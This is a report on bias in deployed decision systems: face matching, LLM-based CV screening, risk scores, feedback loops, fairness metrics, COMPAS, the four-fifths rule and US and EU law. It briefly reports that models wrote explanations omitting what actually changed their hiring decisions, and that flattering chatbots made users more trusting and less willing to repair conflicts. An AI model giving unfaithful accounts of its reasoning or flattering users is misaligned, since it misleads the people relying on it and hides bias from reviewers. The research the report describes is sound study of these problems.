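Face-matching software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the deployer can set a cut-off below which it returns no candidate. A lower cut-off returns more correct matches but also more false ones, and the false matches may not rise equally in every group. If the software tends to give higher scores to photos of two different Black women than to photos of two different White women, a high cut-off will still exclude nearly all false matches in both groups, but as the cut-off is lowered, false matches among Black women will get through first.

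The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. The false match rate is the share of these searches that still returned at least one candidate.

| Cut-off | Right person found, all groups | False matches, White | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, White women | False matches, Black women | False matches, Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
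| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

At a match threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed the right person in 8% of searches (13% for Black volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers). At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was about 100 times that for White women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so a single figure for all Black people would hide that Black women bear most of the risk.

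Lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces the ratio between Black and White women from about 99 to about 5, but widens the gap from 10 percentage points to 57. A deployer who watched only the ratio would think the change had made the system fairer. Computer Weekly reported a similar pattern in an earlier laboratory test of another product, NeoFace, where a significant imbalance against Black people appeared only at lower cut-offs.

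Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. It is unclear how many of the lost leads were correct. A strict cut-off lost few genuine matches on the laboratory's sharp pictures, but it may lose many more on poor ones.

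According to DESIblitz, the chiefs' lead for the database said that the old cut-off was restored to protect the public from dangerous people, and that reissued training and guidance would protect the public from the bias. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) likewise relies on a trained user and an investigating officer, who must both look at every possible match. The laboratory did not test whether this human check removes the bias. The inspectors' later findings about investigators suggest that the check was weaker than the Home Office assumed.

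The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off forces were using, but the Home Office said the software found over 99% of correct matches at the operational cut-off. In the laboratory's test, the software reached 99% only at cut-offs of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The ICO, the data regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, that it had learned of the bias only the week before.

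The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The version tested dated from 2020, and its maker has updated it several times. But newer software does not guarantee equal results. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that gaps between groups persist in the latest American tests.

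A deployer therefore needs error rates for each group at the exact cut-off it uses, and new ones whenever the cut-off changes. A sudden rise in the number of leads, alerts or recommended applicants is a reason to check whether it has changed. A deployer can also pause the system. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face-recognition cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

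### Details added to a prompt

With a language model, the deployer also writes the prompt, which contains the instructions and background that the model receives with each case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether ordinary details in a hiring prompt affect bias. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female applicant, and asked several models whether to offer an interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination.

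With a simple prompt, the warnings kept the gap in interview rates close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. It reached 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

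Asking those three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Across the experiments, the gaps averaged over the four warnings reached 12 points. The models always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men, which is also unfair. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but the bias stayed about the same after they removed that language.

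Taking names off the CVs did not eliminate the bias. When the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, open models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

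They had more success by altering the models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's internal numbers for Black and for White applicants and took the difference, which gave them a direction that represents race. They then moved every applicant's numbers to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A deployer that rents a chatbot usually can't do this because it has no access to the model's internal numbers.

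The study left out detailed job descriptions, which real screening would include, and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Newer models still respond to details about a person. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play invented people from different groups and choose between two actions in everyday situations. They found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In 20 cases about communication, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal channel 39.9% of the time, while White, Black and Asian characters chose it 57.4% of the time. The researchers searched for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, so the count does not measure how common the bias is.

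To check for this problem, a deployer can submit the same application under different names, using the complete prompt that staff use. A pass applies only to that wording, so somebody should run the test again if a manager adds a line about company culture or selectivity.

### Scores without reasons

A reviewer who sees only a score can't tell whether it is based on relevant information. Suppose two benefit applications both have a risk score of 90, one because the claimed hours of childcare don't match the nursery's invoice and the other mainly because the applicant is a foreign national. Only the first deserves a closer look, but the reviewer sees the same score for both.

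The Dutch tax authorities used a model that, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), scored applications for childcare benefit by the risk that they were inaccurate. Officials reviewed high-scoring applications by hand but received no information about why the scores were high. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and Amnesty found that this raised the scores of applicants who were not, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). A press account in the AI Incident Database adds that the system started in 2013 and also treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk.

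The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately and that the scandal brought down the government. The authorities' decision to use nationality was one cause, and the missing reasons were another. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" at the top of a list of reasons could at least have objected.

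The reasons have to come from the calculation itself. Karvonen and Marks found that a language model can write a sensible explanation that leaves out what changed its decision. For a scoring model, the provider can usually show which inputs raised the score and by how much.

A deployer can look for this problem by asking reviewers why they were given a particular file. Reviewers who can answer only that the score was high cannot notice when the reason behind it is irrelevant. Similar systems remain in use elsewhere. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that algorithms in Denmark and France assigned higher risk based on nationality or low income.

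### Feedback loops

When staff act on a system's output, they create new records, which may then influence the system's later output. Suppose that 10% of benefit files are fraudulent in both group A and group B. An old model gives group B higher scores, so inspectors check 70 files from group B and 30 from group A. They find 7 cases of fraud in group B and 3 in group A. Group B therefore accounts for 70% of the fraud in the new records. If the agency divides the next 100 checks in that proportion, inspectors can expect to find 7 and 3 cases again. Each year's records appear to confirm the model, although the fraud rate is the same in both groups.

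Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled police patrols as draws from an urn, with red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Even when the districts have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so patrols can remain unequal.

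The result is worse if the rates differ even slightly. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second district. The drift can be slow. If the true fraud rate in group B were 11%, and the agency divided each year's checks in proportion to the number of frauds it found in each group the year before, group B's share of the checks would rise from 50% to about 72% after ten years and 92% after 25.

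The researchers also ran a simulation with data on drug crime in Oakland, California. In one comparison of two districts, the busier one should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the long run it received all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

Their remedy is to give less weight to discoveries from places that officers visit more often. The benefits agency could divide the number of finds by the number of checks, which gives 10% for both groups (7 out of 70 and 3 out of 30). This works only if inspectors choose files the same way in both groups and examine them equally thoroughly. If they examine group B's files more thoroughly, they will find more there even if the groups are equally honest. The agency would get a fairer comparison by choosing some files at random and checking them all by the same procedure.

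The problem is harder to resolve in hiring, because rejected applicants have no performance records to compare. If other employers use the same vendor's models, these applicants may not get a chance to prove the tool wrong elsewhere. In both settings, the warning sign is that the system's evidence comes only from people it selected.

### Reviewers who learn the system's bias

A biased system can also change the people who work with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first asked 50 people to look briefly at sets of 12 faces and judge whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A model trained on their answers did so 65% of the time. The participants' answers were often inconsistent, so the model could reduce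 its errors by choosing the more common answer more often.

Another 50 people then worked with the model. They gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could change their minds. Before working with it, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61.4% of their first answers were "more sad". They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for that set, so they had learned the bias rather than copied it. People who worked with another person's answers showed no such change.

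A further experiment used a stereotype about jobs. When the researchers asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% showed White men. Participants looked at photographs of six people and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead did not change significantly.

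People may not notice this influence. In a task with moving dots, a biased algorithm affected participants as strongly as an accurate one, but they reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. The accurate algorithm also improved their own judgement, so working with an accurate AI does not make people more biased. The researchers did not test how long the effects last, and they recruited participants from an online platform rather than testing professional reviewers.

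In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, biased AI labels for people's emotions changed viewers' impressions of those people without the viewers noticing. More recently, Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which of the AI characters' choices most needed review for bias. When female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an alarm on meeting a stranger, one participant objected to the portrayal of women as fearful, while another found it realistic. A reviewer who already holds a stereotype, or has picked it up from the system, may not recognize it as bias.

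*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more trusting of the chatbots. The study concerned personal conflicts, not bias against groups, but it is further evidence that people may trust a system that worsens their social judgement.

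An employer can check its own recruiters for this effect. It can have them assess a set of CVs without recommendations before they start using the tool, then a comparable set, also without recommendations, some months later. If their decisions have shifted towards the group the tool favours, switching the tool off may not be enough to remove the bias.

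## Choosing a measure of fairness and calculating it

To tell whether a tool treats two groups equally, a deployer has to choose a figure to compare. It could compare the share of each group that the tool recommends, the share of suitable people in each group that it misses, or how often its recommendations for each group turn out to be right. A tool can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

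### The CV-screening tool in numbers

Suppose that 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 120 of the 400 in group B are qualified. The base rate, the share of a group that is qualified, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. In both groups, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. Assume for now that somebody knows for certain who is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
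|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 120 |
| Qualified and recommended | 240 | 96 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 60 | 56 |
| All recommended | 300 | 152 |

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means a person is qualified, Ŷ = 1 means the tool recommends them, and G is their group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of people in group A whom the tool recommends.

### Measures that compare groups

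Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the tool to recommend the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The CV tool fails this measure because it recommends 50% of group A and 38% of group B. The measure protects everyone in a group, qualified or not, from getting fewer opportunities than people in the other group. It requires no information about who is qualified, so it is easy to calculate and still works when nobody trusts the records. Its main weakness, as Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, is that when base rates differ, an employer can satisfy it by picking unqualified people from the group with the lower base rate. To match group A's 50%, the tool would need to recommend 200 people from group B, at least 80 of them unqualified.

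Conditional demographic parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect Q, such as holding a licence that the job requires:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Q = q) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Q = q)

The measure protects people who meet the same requirement from unequal treatment, but the result depends on the choice of Q. Kaya and Bogers (2026) used the measure on a Danish recruiting platform in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* and note that it becomes ordinary demographic parity if Q includes every CV in the database. It is also a mistake to condition on something that is itself unfair. If supervisors gave people from group B unfairly low ratings, comparing people with equal ratings will not reveal that unfairness.

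Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures in 2016 that take qualifications into account. Equal opportunity requires the tool to recommend the same share of the qualified people in each group, a share known as the true positive rate (TPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The CV tool passes because it recommends 80% of the qualified people in each group. This measure is meant to prevent qualified people from being missed more often because of their group. It does not require equal numbers of recommendations, and group B still gets far fewer.

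Equalised odds adds the same requirement for unqualified people, whose chance of a recommendation is the false positive rate (FPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The tool also meets this extra condition, at 20% in both groups. In hiring, the condition prevents unqualified people in one group from getting more chances than those in the other. It matters more when the system looks for something bad, such as fraud, because a false positive then puts an innocent person under suspicion.

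Predictive parity starts from the recommendation and asks how often it is right. Among the people whom the tool recommends, the same share should be qualified in each group. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The tool fails on this measure because 240 of the 300 recommended applicants in group A are qualified (80%), but only 96 of the 152 in group B are (63%). The measure protects the recruiter, who wants a recommendation to be equally reliable for both groups. It also protects the 96 qualified applicants recommended from group B, because a recruiter who learns that the recommendation is less reliable for their group may start to discount it.

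Calibration applies the same idea to every score S instead of only to the final yes or no:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Calibration protects people from a score that means something different for their group than for others. A tool can be calibrated and still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose the CV tool gives recommended applicants a score of either 0.9 or 0.6, and about 90% of people with the higher score and 60% of those with the lower score are qualified, whatever their group. If 200 of the 300 recommended applicants in group A have the higher score, but only 16 of the 152 in group B do, the shares of qualified people are again 80% and 63%. The shares differ, even though each score is equally reliable for both groups, because a larger proportion of group A has the higher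 score.

### Measures that compare individuals

A tool could meet equalised odds and still give two people with nearly identical CVs very different scores. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, rules this out by requiring similar people to get similar results. In symbols, for any two people i and j:

|S(i) − S(j)| ≤ d(i, j)

The function d measures how different two people are in ways that matter for the decision, and their scores may differ by no more than that amount. This measure of fairness protects each applicant, including someone whose group is too small for statistical comparison. Choosing d is difficult. If an employer counts an unbroken career as relevant, a woman who took three years off for her children is not similar to a man who took no time off, and the tool may score her lower without breaking the rule.

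Counterfactual fairness asks whether a particular person would have got the same result if they had belonged to the other group. For a person in group B with characteristics x, the condition is:

P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = B)

The arrow means "if the group had been". Group membership may influence someone's school, job history and hobbies, so the calculation has to change those as well. That requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. Nobody can check such a model completely, because no one lives in both groups. Some researchers run a simpler test in which they change only the name on a CV. This shows whether a tool reacts to the name, but not whether it penalises a career shaped partly by the person's group membership.

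### Why the conflict cannot be tuned away

The CV tool meets equalised odds but fails predictive parity. Even a better tool could almost never meet both, as long as base rates differ and it still makes mistakes.

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The tool correctly recommends TPR × p × N of them and wrongly recommends FPR × (1 − p) × N. Dividing the wrong recommendations by the right ones gives:

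(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Solving for the false positive rate gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only p differs on the right-hand side of the identity, so their false positive rates must differ. The identity holds at every cut-off and for every prediction method.

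Suppose the employer requires a PPV of 80% in group B as well, and keeps the TPR at 80%. The false positive rate in group B then has to fall from 20% to 8.6%, which means recommending 24 unqualified people instead of 56. An unqualified applicant from group A would be more than twice as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. Keeping the false positive rate at 20% while reaching the same PPV would be impossible, because the tool would have to recommend 187% of the qualified people in group B.

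Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They required a score of 0.7 to mean a 70% chance in both groups, which is a stricter form of calibration. They also required the average score of qualified people, x, to be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of unqualified people, y. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so p × x + (1 − p) × y = p. In group A, where p is 0.5, this gives y = 1 − x. In group B, where p is 0.3, it gives 0.7y = 0.3(1 − x). Both equations hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, the requirements can all be met only if the two groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues add that the result also applies to scores that people assign, so replacing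 the tool with a panel of recruiters would not avoid it.

Demographic parity is even harder to reconcile with the other measures. A perfect CV tool would recommend all 300 qualified people in group A and all 120 in group B, and nobody else. It would meet equalised odds and predictive parity, but its selection rates would be 50% and 30%, which are further apart than the rates of the tool that makes mistakes.

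### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict came to public attention through COMPAS, software from Northpointe that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared its scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

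Northpointe replied that COMPAS met predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Other critics of the investigation found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. In those data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable ratings had to have different error rates for the two groups.

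The imbalance persisted at a cut-off of 7 for "high risk", as well as at ProPublica's cut-off of scores above 4, which some critics thought too low. Defendants' records explained only part of it. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

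By the same identity, if Black defendants had had the same error rates as white defendants, a high-risk rating would have been correct for about 70% of them, compared with 59% of white defendants. Equal error rates would have resolved the complaint made by Northpointe's critics, but a judge who took the rating at face value would have treated a riskier group of Black defendants the same as a less risky group of white ones.

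Which failure matters more depends on how a court uses the rating. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants get the longest permitted sentence and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence length between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If a high-risk rating added one year and the gap were 20 percentage points, people in the worse-off group who would not reoffend would serve about ten weeks more on average. If the rating led to job training instead, the same gap could benefit that group. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", so mathematics can't settle which failure matters more.

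### When the conflict matters less

All these calculations assume that the base rates are correct, but a base rate is only as reliable as the labels behind it. Suppose that 200 people in group B are actually qualified, but managers failed to recognise 80 of them. The tool recommends 96 of the 120 whom the managers recognised. It recommends the other 80 at the same rate as unqualified people, 20%, which adds 16. The tool seemed to offer equal opportunity, but it recommends only 112 of the 200 qualified people in group B, or 56%, compared with 80% in group A. Because the true base rates are now equal, it is mathematically possible for a better tool to meet every group measure at once.

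The same doubt affects COMPAS. A court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the data record only those the authorities caught. Chouldechova cites FBI clearance rates of 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, some of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. This argument needs evidence, however, because anyone can make two base rates equal by assuming that the labels are wrong, and in some cases the groups really do differ.

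Accepting small gaps also makes the conflict less severe. To give Black and white defendants exactly the same PPV and the same false positive rate, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova found that letting the two PPVs differ by five percentage points makes many more combinations of error rates possible. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Accepting small gaps therefore helps most when base rates are already close.

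In the CV example, the proportions of qualified people in the two groups are 20 points apart. Suppose the software company improves the tool so that it recommends only 40 of the 280 unqualified people in group B and still finds 96 of the qualified ones. The gap in PPV narrows from 17 points to 9, but a 6-point gap opens in false positive rates. An employer might reasonably accept that, but it should decide what gaps are acceptable before seeing the results.

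Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ between groups may sometimes be the best choice, and that setting a different cut-off for each group can achieve this. American employers can't openly set different cut-offs by race or sex, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids them on employment tests.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit for hiring is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US regulation. It applies to the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The CV tool's ratio is 38% divided by 50%, or 0.76, which is below the limit. Eight more recommendations in group B would raise the ratio to exactly 0.8.

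The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the guidelines in 1978, seven years after *Griggs*. The rule gave inspectors a quick way to decide which employers to look at more closely. Kaya and Bogers call it a rule of thumb and warn that it may not be suitable in the EU.

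With few applicants, the result depends heavily on chance. Suppose 20 people from group A and 10 from group B apply, and the tool recommends 10 from group A and 3 from group B. The ratio is 0.6, a clear failure, but one more recommendation in group B would raise it to 0.8, a pass. Even a tool that decided each case by coin toss would produce a ratio below 0.8 against group B about 27% of the time. Under the guidelines, a larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

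An employer should therefore calculate how likely a gap of that size is to arise by chance. In the CV example, if the tool really recommended both groups at the same rate, a gap as large as 12 points would arise only about twice in 10,000 such rounds of hiring. Combining data from several jobs gives a larger sample but can hide a gap in one of them.

Large employers face the opposite problem. If a tool recommends 50% of the 10,000 applicants in one group and 42% of the 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.84 and the tool passes, although it recommends 800 fewer people from the second group. The ratio is also not very informative when a tool selects nearly everyone. Selection rates of 95% and 80% pass, but the tool rejects applicants in the second group at four times the rate of the first.

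### The current US federal position on disparate impact

The federal government now largely opposes disparate impact, the legal theory behind this rule. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory. The Justice Department says the June 2026 opinion calling the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional helps carry out that order.

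The opinion lets employers give a weaker justification and requires more of the people who sue them. Plaintiffs cannot win by pointing to an alternative practice whose cost or effectiveness is open to reasonable debate. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to validation studies, in which employers show that a test measures or predicts performance at work. It counts between 19 and 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending on the type of study. But it accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and it does not address claims about age.

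Other agencies have followed. OPM, the federal personnel office, removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations but still requires selection to be job-related. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports a similar change for schools, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports one at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers.

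The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 withdrawing its interpretation of the guidelines, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The guidelines gave employers an accepted method of proving that a test was job-related, which employers found useful. The withdrawal would take that away, though courts may continue to use the method.

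Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a rebuttal by former EEOC leaders, who argue that Title VII has covered more than intentional discrimination since 1964 and call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" on automated hiring. The law firm adds that the opinion does not bind the courts. American employers face less risk from federal agencies than they did two years ago, but applicants and states can still bring claims. Employers therefore have good reason to continue calculating impact ratios and to keep their validation records.

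### Which measure suits which decision

Demographic parity has a practical advantage in hiring because an employer can compare selection rates without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed. Chouldechova also considers it well suited to employment and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. An employer can use the impact ratio to flag a possible problem, then check whether the gap remains among people who meet the job's real requirements. If the employer can reliably measure who is qualified, equal opportunity is a better guide to whether the tool treats qualified people fairly. Predictive parity is easier to check than equal opportunity if the employer hires most of the people the tool recommends, because it depends only on how the recommended people perform.

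A bank has a similar problem, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. It can check whether its scores are calibrated for those borrowers, and it has a strong reason to, because if the same score meant more defaults in one group, loan officers would be tempted to treat that group differently. Equal opportunity protects applicants who would have repaid from being turned away, though the bank may have to lend to some applicants below its cut-off to measure it. Equalised odds is more appealing here than in hiring, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower as well as the bank. For the same reason, approving bad loans to close a gap in approval rates would be a poor way to help a disadvantaged group.

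Demographic parity makes little sense for a medical diagnosis if the disease is more common in one group. Patients and doctors need calibrated risks because they weigh the risk of illness against the risk of treatment. The choice of outcome matters as much as the formula. For example, the software that chose patients for extra care was close to calibrated for cost but not for illness. Equal opportunity directly addresses the harm when the main danger is a missed disease, as it was when a standard model overlooked more illness in Black patients' chest X-rays. If a positive result leads to surgery or another risky procedure, false positive rates matter too.

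In policing, the worst mistake is often to suspect an innocent person, which makes a strong case for comparing false positive rates. The face-matching software that British police use would have looked acceptable on its overall success rate, even at cut-offs where it returned far more false matches for Black women than for white women. Police can easily check predictive parity by counting how many of their searches find something, but that count depends on whom they chose to search. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. Kleinberg and colleagues consider calibration crucial for such predictions, but think it may be important to know when errors fall more heavily on one group.

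## Testing a system for unfair decisions and for stereotypes

An employer that has chosen a fairness measure still needs to know which group each applicant belongs to and work out which decisions to count together. Mistakes at either step can hide a bias or make it seem to favour the wrong group. Chatbots and image generators need different tests.

### Obtaining data about groups

An employer has to record applicants' ethnicity to compare recommendation rates across ethnic groups. European data protection law treats ethnicity as a special category of personal data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation, and generally forbids organisations to process such data without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not special categories, so it is easier to test for differences between those groups.

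In July 2026 the EU added Article 4a to the AI Act, which makes an exception for bias testing. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text. Providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, may process special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers and the providers of other systems may do so if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. All of them must meet six conditions:

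1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
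6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The article permits deployers to run such tests but does not require them to. On a strict reading, the fourth condition would prevent an employer from sending the data to an outside auditor, though the auditor could write the calculations for the employer to run. Because of the fifth condition, it is sensible to save the totals for each group, without personal details, to compare with next year's results.

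Applicants may also decline to answer demographic questions. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. A tester can compare how often the tool recommends people who answered and people who did not. If the rates differ a lot, results for those who answered may not apply to everyone.

### Analysing each job separately

Suppose an employer uses the same tool for two jobs, and the tool advances these applicants:

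| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 (60%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0.75, against group B |
| Job 2 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75, against group B |
| Both jobs together | 120 of 400 (30%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) | 0.80, against group A |

Group B is hired at a lower rate than group A in each job, by enough to fail the four-fifths rule, but looks favoured when the employer combines the figures for the jobs. Most of group B applied for job 1, which is much easier to get, while most of group A applied for job 2, so the combined rates mainly reflect which job people applied for. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

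Testing each job separately means smaller samples. In job 2, a gap of five percentage points or more would arise by chance about 27% of the time if the tool treated both groups alike. The employer can reduce this problem by comparing the groups within each job and then combining the results. In job 1, the tool advanced 195 of 400 applicants. At that rate, about 146 people from group B would have advanced, but only 135 did. In job 2, the same calculation gives about 19 people from group B, but only 15 advanced. Over the two jobs, group B is therefore about 15 people short, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance only about six times in 1,000.

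### What the pymetrics data showed

Bommasani and colleagues showed how much pooling can hide in practice. They studied 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. The positions were at 156 employers in 11 industries, including finance, manufacturing and warehousing. The vendor could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

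Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate divided by the highest is 0.90, which is above four fifths. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same reassuring result in an earlier study.

US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis position by position. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a standard test, which divides the gap by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

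z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. In the earlier CV example, the tool recommended 50% of 600 people and 38% of 400, which gives a z of 3.7.

Running this test hundreds of times will produce some false alarms. The researchers could test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. Even if there were no bias, chance could push up to about 19 of them past the 1.96 threshold. They therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that false alarms should make up no more than about 5% of the positions flagged.

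| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

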